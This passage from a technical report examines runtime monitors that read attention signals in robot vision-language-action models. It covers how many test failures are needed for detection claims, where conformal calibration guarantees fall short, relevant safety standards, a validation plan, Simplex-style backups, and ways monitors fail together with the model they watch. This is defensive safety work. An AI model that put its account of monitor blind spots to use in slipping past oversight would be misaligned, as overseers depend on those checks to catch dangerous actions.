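Failures are rarely independent, though. Darwish and colleagues started each task with every object in the same place, in a simulator with no randomness, so only the wording of the instruction varied within a task. Similar failures provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per task and ρ is how strongly outcomes within a task correlate. With 30 failures from each of ten tasks and a ρ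 of only 0.1, the 300 failures are equivalent to about 77 independent ones. Detecting all of them would then support a miss rate below roughly 4%, rather than 1%.

### Rare dangers and frequent stops

The safety claim for a control input is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. If these failures occur at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. For a rate of one failure in ten million hours, T is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run day and night for 3.4 years without a dangerous failure or a change to the model. The KNOWS filter gets an attention reading every 0.4 seconds, so it would get 90 billion readings in ten million hours.

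Testing alone can't support such a claim for a model that its developers update every few months. With a separate safeguard, the monitor needs much less testing. Suppose a robot begins a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and a conventional safeguard fails to stop one in 1,000 of these. That leaves one unstopped movement per million hours, so the attention monitor only has to catch nine out of ten of those, and catching 29 out of 29 in testing is enough to show this. But the 29 test cases have to resemble the movements that get past the safeguard. If the monitor tends to miss the same movements as the safeguard, multiplying their miss rates understates the risk.

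False stops are easier to measure because successful runs are plentiful. OGAM wrongly stopped 4.2% of π0.5's successes. A robot doing 20-second tasks back to back completes 180 an hour, so it would be wrongly stopped seven or eight times an hour. The rate would have to be 0.07% for the robot to average one false stop in an eight-hour shift. Showing that rate takes about 4,300 successful runs without a false stop, or 24 hours of continuous work.

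### What conformal calibration guarantees

Many robot monitors, including OGAM, set their threshold by conformal calibration, which ranks the scores of past successful runs. This can give a narrow mathematical guarantee. If a developer sets the threshold using successful runs not otherwise used to build the monitor, and aims for 5% false stops, a new successful run has at most a 5% chance of a false stop, provided it is exchangeable with the earlier ones. Exchangeable means that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely.

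*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that the 5% is an average over all the sets of runs the developer might have collected. With the threshold at the 114th of 119 scores, the actual false-stop rate has a 45% chance of being above 5%, and a 5% chance of being above 8.6%. To be 95% confident of a rate no higher than 5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold to the 118th score and would then miss more failures. This variation between sets of runs probably helps explain why Podolinsky and colleagues found that an ordinary conformal threshold met its target in only 57 to 71% of trials, even on familiar tasks.

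Exchangeability is also hard to maintain. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) says the guarantee may not hold in use if hardware wears, sensors drift, or the surroundings or operators' behaviour change. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) limits its guarantee to successful runs in familiar conditions. According to *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), researchers routinely calibrate on familiar tasks and test on new ones, where the assumption holds "approximately". That seems optimistic, because such thresholds rarely met their targets on new tasks in the VLA-TuG tests.

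The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A monitor that ignored the robot and stopped 5% of runs at random would satisfy it while catching only 5% of failures. Calibrating only on successful runs can't rule this out, because it gives no information about how failures score.

Developers have tried two ways to deal with changing conditions. In one, *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a hidden-state monitor on deliberately altered scenes and instructions. This improved detection in changed conditions, in simulation and on a real robot. However, it did not restore the formal guarantee, and the monitor may still fail under other kinds of change.

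The other method adjusts the threshold during operation to keep the alarm rate on target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that such a threshold also adapts to slow faults that resemble harmless drift. If a robot's camera mount loosened over a month, the monitor's scores might rise gradually, and the threshold would rise with them. The alarm rate would stay at 5% while the robot's aim got worse, so a steady alarm rate is not evidence that a monitor still works.

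### What safety standards ask for

The figure of one dangerous failure in ten million hours comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. It is the upper limit at safety integrity level 3, the second-highest level, for safety functions that operate continuously. The standard also sets requirements for how developers design, check and modify a system, because tests alone can rarely demonstrate such a low rate.

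The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the third edition as expected in early 2027, and voting on parts 2 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. In part 2, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adds requirements on diagnostic functions and on common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several protections at once. These failures are a serious concern for an attention monitor because it depends on the same camera and network as the model it monitors. Part 7 revises the guidance on "proven in use" evidence and adds explanations and examples. For a robot model, hours of past operation would be useful evidence only if the model and its conditions of use had stayed much the same.

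For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. An attention head that attends to the wrong object usually falls under ISO 21448, because the software is running as designed. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

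ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to machine learning. ISO already plans to revise this first edition. The final draft has chapters on assurance arguments, data, and the verification of AI systems, with sections on categories of evidence and the design of thresholds. Its scope excludes the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, so a developer can't expect it to settle whether attention weights count as evidence and would have to argue for them in the safety case.

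Aviation guidance is more specific about internal signals. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper that lists saliency maps and visualisations of a network's activations as possible ways to explain an output. EASA describes these examples as illustrative, and they apply mainly to an older type of image network. The paper also makes explanations conditional on learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer trained and tested the model properly. An attention map could therefore help investigate a model's behaviour, but it could not replace performance tests.

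The same paper calls for a measure of confidence in each output and for checks that inputs and outputs stay within specified limits. An attention signal might contribute to the confidence measure, but only after the developer has shown how the signal's values relate to actual errors.

These rules are still changing. In June 2026, EASA released a third version of the paper for comment, covering reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. ED-324, an aviation standard for machine learning, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

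EASA (2026) proposes that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if an independent check fully verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. By the same logic, an attention alarm that backs up a working safeguard would need far less evidence than a filter like KNOWS, which has no independent check on its choice of target.

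### Does the monitor make the system safer?

A monitor can meet its detection target and still make a robot more dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that stopping can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. Salvi and colleagues judge monitors by how many hazardous situations they prevent and how much they reduce the whole system's ability to do its job.

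Suppose a robot would fail dangerously in 100 of 10,000 runs, and its monitor stops 80 of these in time. At a false-stop rate of 4.2%, the monitor also interrupts 416 of the other 9,900 runs, for a total of 496 stops. If a harmful stop is as bad as a failure, the monitor helps only if fewer than 16% of stops cause harm (80/496). This limit is lower for a more reliable robot. If the robot would fail in only 10 runs, the monitor would prevent 8 failures with 428 stops, and the limit would be 1.9%.

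Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the share of alarms that are real from

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of runs that fail, β the guaranteed detection rate and α the maximum false-alarm rate. In their tests, the limit was 58 to 71%. For a robot that fails in 1% of runs, with a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is only 13%.

The choice of what to count can also make a monitor look safer than it is. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a collision monitor for a simulated self-driving car and measures false alarms as a share of video frames. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate could mean a false alarm every two seconds if the errors were scattered. The paper also counts a frame as dangerous if a collision follows within three seconds, so an alarm a tenth of a second before the crash counts as correct. It acknowledges that the three-second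 window does not guarantee enough time to intervene. For a safety role, the useful measures are false alarms per hour and the share of failures caught early enough for the system to prevent harm.

### A validation plan

The developer should start with the tests that take the least effort, so that a monitor with a basic flaw never reaches a working robot. The developer sets the limit for each test before running it.

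| Step | What to do | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causal check | Move, swap or remove the object that matters, and leave everything else alone | The signal doesn't follow the object, or responds as strongly to irrelevant changes |
| 2. Held-out tasks | Fix the heads and the threshold, then run new tasks | The lower confidence limit on detection is below the claimed rate, or false alarms may exceed their limit |
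| 3. Shifted conditions | Change the light, camera angle, objects and wording | The monitor misses its target in any condition that the claim covers |
| 4. Simple baselines | Give a timer and a monitor of the robot's actions the same false-stop rate | Either baseline catches as many failures, as early |
| 5. Whole system | Let the monitor intervene, and compare with runs without it | Total harm doesn't fall, or the robot loses more work than the agreed limit |
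| 6. Silent operation | Record the monitor's alarms next to a safeguard already in use | It misses too many real incidents, or raises too many false alarms per hour |
| 7. Re-testing | Repeat the earlier steps after each change to the model | Any earlier limit no longer holds |

If attention fails the causal check, it may still be useful as an alarm, but the developer can then make claims about the alarm only for conditions they have tested. A failure should end the project if attention was meant to be a control input, because the filter could exempt the wrong object.

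A signal also fails the test on held-out tasks if there is too little data. Detecting 11 out of 11 failures isn't enough to claim 90% detection, because it only supports a claim of 76%. The developer can collect more failures, but can't adjust the threshold and then test it again on the same runs.

If a monitor works in daylight but not at dusk, the developer can limit the claim to daylight. The robot then needs a reliable way to detect that the light has changed, which is the purpose of the input checks in EASA's guidance. A list of conditions written in advance will miss some of the worst ones, so Cheng and colleagues used a search to find traffic scenes in which their monitor is wrong. Retraining on those scenes raised the monitor's F1 score on dangerous scenes it had previously missed, and the gain was up to 9.7 percentage points larger than with the best alternative. Scenes used for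 retraining can't be reused in the final test. If an attack is plausible, this stage should also include adversarial tests.

The baseline comparison should use the same runs for every monitor and focus on the failures that only one of them catches. If attention and action monitoring disagree on five failures and attention catches all five, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 32. OGAM clearly outperformed action monitoring only on OpenVLA, so developers using the other three robot models have little reason yet to choose attention.

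The whole-system test has to include real interventions, since a recording can't show whether the robot drops its load when it stops. These tests should begin in simulation and continue on hardware with replaceable objects and no people nearby.

Silent operation comes after this because it takes place during real work. The existing safeguard stays in charge, and the attention monitor only records when it would have acted. The developer can then measure false alarms accurately, because the monitor doesn't stop runs that might have succeeded. The developer also has to review a random sample of runs in which neither system raised an alarm, or failures that both miss will never appear in the results. A few weeks without a dangerous miss prove little about rare failures. At 95% confidence, 1,000 hours without one only shows that such misses occur less than about once in 333 hours.

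Safety-related software generally needs re-testing after it changes. IEC (2010) sets requirements for organisations that modify such software, and the robot-safety survey warns that evidence for one configuration may not hold after a material change. For an attention monitor, material changes include fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and a new camera. Repeating the full test plan each time could be expensive, so a developer might first run the same recorded images through the old and new models. If the attention signals differ noticeably, the earlier tests no longer support the old threshold and have to be redone. If the signals match closely, a smaller test may be enough, but it still has to include new failures, because the updated model may fail in ways that the old recordings don't contain.

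## What should take over when the attention signal fails?

Even a monitor that has passed every test will sometimes give a wrong reading or none at all. The signal can go missing because the software doesn't return the attention weights, or it can arrive too late to matter. It can get stuck, for example when a camera freezes and the model keeps processing the same picture. It can be clear but point to the wrong object. It can also be wrong together with the policy, so the arm heads for the vase and the monitor detects nothing unusual.

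A timer can catch a missing or late signal. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends setting a maximum age for the data a robot acts on, and restricting the robot when the data is older than that. A timer doesn't catch a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture with new timestamps. Checking that the picture changes when the arm moves would catch it.

The monitors from earlier sections would react differently to a frozen picture. The navigation alarm goes off when attention fails to sharpen for nine steps, so it would probably catch the freeze, more or less by accident. OGAM allows for waiting, so only its completion cost would reveal the problem, probably late in the task. The KNOWS filter would keep exempting the same object even after the robot should have moved on to another.

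No timer can reveal a reading that is fresh, clear and wrong.

### Getting the weights out of the model

Most current models compute attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which process the scores in small blocks and never store the full table of weights. Attention Tracker needs those weights, so Gupta and Tembey had to run it with a slower implementation. One of their two models, Qwen3.6, is also a hybrid with full attention in only one layer out of four, so a monitor has far fewer heads to choose from.

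The slower implementation needs a lot of memory. In a test by Kawasaki and Lee with an input of 2,048 tokens, extracting all the attention weights raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB, while a classifier that reads hidden states needed only 2.2 GB. The table of weights grows with the square of the input length, so an input ten times as long would need roughly 790 GB for the weights alone. Yet both attention detectors in the test use only the last token's weights, one row out of 2,048 in each head. Kawasaki and Lee suggest extracting only that row but did not build a version that does so.

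Park and colleagues did something similar for KNOWS. They ran the fused kernel as usual and saved the inputs to the model's attention layers. After the model returned its actions, they recomputed one head's queries for the action tokens and keys for the image patches, then applied the softmax to that small block. This is why reading the head takes only 0.8 milliseconds. But the recomputation has to match what the model does. If an update changed how the model encodes positions and the monitor's copy stayed the same, the monitor would compute plausible but wrong weights, so a developer should compare the recomputed weights with those from the slower implementation after every update.

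Some attention signals don't require the weights at all. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, extended the fused kernel so that it returns summary numbers such as entropy. For scores s and weights a, the entropy before scaling is

ln(Σ eˢ) − Σ a × s

FlashAttention already keeps a running total of eˢ as it works through the blocks, and the new kernel also keeps a running total of s × eˢ. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives an entropy of 2.41 − 1.58 = 0.83, the same value as calculating it from the individual weights.

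Volodichev and colleagues computed the statistics behind five published detectors in every head and layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. This added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. Entropy and the share of attention on a stretch of text take little extra computation. The total attention that each position receives, which a monitor could use to find attention sinks, takes much more because it requires a second pass over the scores. They measured this on a data-centre processor, so the overhead on a robot's computer could be different. Their kernel also doesn't compute gradients, which OGAM requires.

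### When the model and its monitor fail together

The attention signal and the robot's action come from the same cameras and the same forward pass (one run of the network), so a single fault can cause a dangerous action and also keep the monitor from detecting it.

Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor normally misses 10% of mistakes. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistake, the monitor misses about one mistake per 1,000 runs. But if glare causes half of the mistakes and always makes the monitor fail too, the monitor misses all five of those and 10% of the other five, an average of 5.5 per 1,000 runs.

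When Zhang and colleagues tested three robot models by moving the requested object, attention from the object's name followed it in π0.5, even though the arm usually didn't. In π0 and π0-FAST, neither followed it. A monitor that compared this attention with the arm's destination could have caught the mistake in π0.5, but probably not in the other two. Even though all three models started from the same vision-language model and had the same final training on the test tasks, a developer could not have assumed that a monitor for one would work for the others.

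A second copy of the model doesn't solve this, because it would probably make the same mistake from the same picture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, cites evidence from nuclear plants that faults shared by identical copies of software are the main common-cause concern there. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. A robot could use a laser scanner, joint sensors or a force sensor in the wrist, for example. Even different sensors can share a clock, a power supply or a calibration error, so the developer has to check for shared faults.

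### A simple controller as backup

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to Sha (2001), is a standard way to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. It pairs a complex controller, such as a learned robot model, with a backup simple enough to verify. A checker tracks the system's state and switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers have used this design in flight control and spacecraft.

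For a slow vehicle, the backup could just be a brake. The checker would then compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the braking deceleration. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 17.5 cm. The checker brakes when a laser scanner detects a stationary obstacle at that distance, plus a margin for sensor error. It needs no information about the instruction, the robot's target or the model's attention.

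The main advantage of this design is that developers can retrain the complex controller without redoing the safety case, which depends on the checker and the backup instead. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks this separation. A checker that depends on attention would break it too, because retraining the controller can change what its attention weights mean.

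*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes how tests supply known failures and thresholds for a Simplex system, while formal verification supplies safety limits. An attention alarm is supported only by tests, so it can add to a verified checker but can't replace it.

Simplex lets the complex controller act only where the backup is certain to recover, so a weak backup may keep the robot from doing much of its job. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that eases this restriction by having several backups and working out during operation which one fits the current conditions. The system remained safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

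### Attention as a veto

A Simplex system can safely use attention as an extra reason to stop, but should not use it as the only grounds for continuing. The table compares these two roles when a verified checker is also present and stopping is safe.

| How the signal fails | Attention can only add a stop | Attention can lift a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The checker works alone | No object is exempt, so the task halts |
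| Late or stuck | The extra stop comes late or never | An old exemption remains in force |
| Confidently wrong | A needless stop, or no extra stop | The wrong object loses its protection |
| Wrong together with the policy | No extra stop | The object the arm is wrongly heading for loses its protection |

In the middle column, the robot is never less safe than with the checker alone, although it may stop more often. In the last column, three of the four failures remove a protection.

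KNOWS breaks this rule because it exempts an object whenever the attention reading is clear. If an exemption also required the instruction to call for contact with the object, attention could only withhold an exemption, and the filter would comply with the rule.

A force limit would also reduce the harm from a wrong exemption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that the task model should not be able to override local protection against collisions and excessive force. A gripper with such a limit might still tip over a wrongly exempted vase but would be less likely to crush it.

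### What published systems fall back on

KNOWS makes an emergency stop only when its filter permits no movement, not even standing still, which is very late. Standing still satisfies the filter's rule as long as the margin to every obstacle is positive, so unless the solver fails, the emergency stop can trigger only after the estimated margin to at least one obstacle has become negative. The filter also leaves the gripper's open-or-close command unchanged, so a stopped arm might still drop what it is holding.

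When no object clearly gets the most attention, KNOWS treats everything in the scene as an obstacle. This is a good default while the gripper is in open space, because the robot only loses time. It works less well when the gripper is already closing around a cup of hot tea. The cup would then count as an obstacle with a negative margin, and the filter would try to move the gripper away from it. A better default in that case would be to hold still and keep the grip unchanged.

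When Jeong and colleagues' robot returns to its last checkpoint, its policy steers by laser scanner, so a misleading camera image does not affect how it avoids obstacles. This is an advantage over the two fallbacks in KNOWS, which rely on the filter's own estimate of obstacle positions.

The checkpoint system also has weaknesses. The alarm takes nine steps to trigger, so positions saved during those steps may already be off the route, and the robot should return to an earlier one. The policy that steers it back is also a learned network, not a verified controller. In simulation, it collided in 10.6% of runs, compared with 7.8% for an older method that treats obstacles as repelling forces. The older method reached its goal in only 57.4% of runs, compared with 87.3% for the learned policy. Apart from collisions, it failed mostly by getting stuck or running out of time. The learned policy is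 clearly better for ordinary navigation, but the older method may be the better fallback, because a fallback that gets stuck is usually preferable to one that collides.

The robot may repeat its mistake after returning, so it also needs to stop and call a person after a set number of attempts.

### How far the robot travels first

A fallback helps only if it starts in time. The table shows how far a robot would travel at 0.5 m/s, the top speed of Jeong and colleagues' robot, before each system could react. OGAM and KNOWS were built for robot arms, so the speed is only illustrative for them.

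| What has to happen first | Time | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One step of the KNOWS filter | 0.05 s | 2.5 cm |
| A new attention reading in KNOWS | 0.4 s | 20 cm |
| Earliest possible OGAM stop | 5 s | 2.5 m |
| Nine steps of the navigation alarm | About 30 s | Up to 15 m |

If an obstacle is 20 cm away and the robot needs 12.5 cm to brake, it has 7.5 cm, or 0.15 seconds, to detect the obstacle and react. OGAM would need more than 30 times as long. The robot could travel the whole 20 cm just waiting for a new attention reading in KNOWS. To prevent this collision, the robot needs a distance sensor connected to the brake.

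If the robot's attention strays later in the run, OGAM still needs three seconds of sustained deviation, or 1.5 m of travel. Shortening that period would stop the robot sooner but probably cause more false stops, since Darwish and colleagues included it to tolerate brief detours. The robot model also limits how quickly a monitor can react. OpenVLA produces an attention map every 0.1 seconds, but π0.5 produces only one a second in these tests, so a monitor gets only about three readings in three seconds.

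Monitors this slow can't prevent a collision that is about to happen, but they can still catch a failing task. A robot that has spent five seconds reaching for the wrong bowl has wasted little time, and stopping it may prevent a later accident.

### When stopping is dangerous

For an email agent, stopping is usually safe. If the attention signal is missing or suspicious, the agent can hold a payment until the user approves it, and the main downside is a delay.

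*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests task-specific responses for robots that can't safely stop, such as one carrying a person. Depending on the task, the robot might move to a stable position, put the load down or back away with reduced force. The developer has to choose the response before the robot starts work, and the robot needs enough battery power and working sensors left to carry it out.

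An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup must keep it flying and land it safely. A car that stops in its lane on a motorway may be hit from behind. The safe response may be to slow down gradually and pull over, but this works only if there is somewhere to pull over. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes methods that check whether a fallback is possible before the car begins a manoeuvre. At 30 m/s, a car travels 150 m in five seconds, so an alarm as slow as OGAM's would come far too late for a sudden hazard.

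In these settings, even a veto based on attention can cause harm, because a false alarm could trigger an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre. Attention should therefore trigger only responses that are easy to reverse and safe even when the alarm is wrong. A robot could slow from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s, cutting its braking distance from 12.5 cm to 0.5 cm. A car could increase its following distance and alert the driver. Hard braking or an emergency landing should require evidence from a sensor or checker that doesn't depend on the model's attention.
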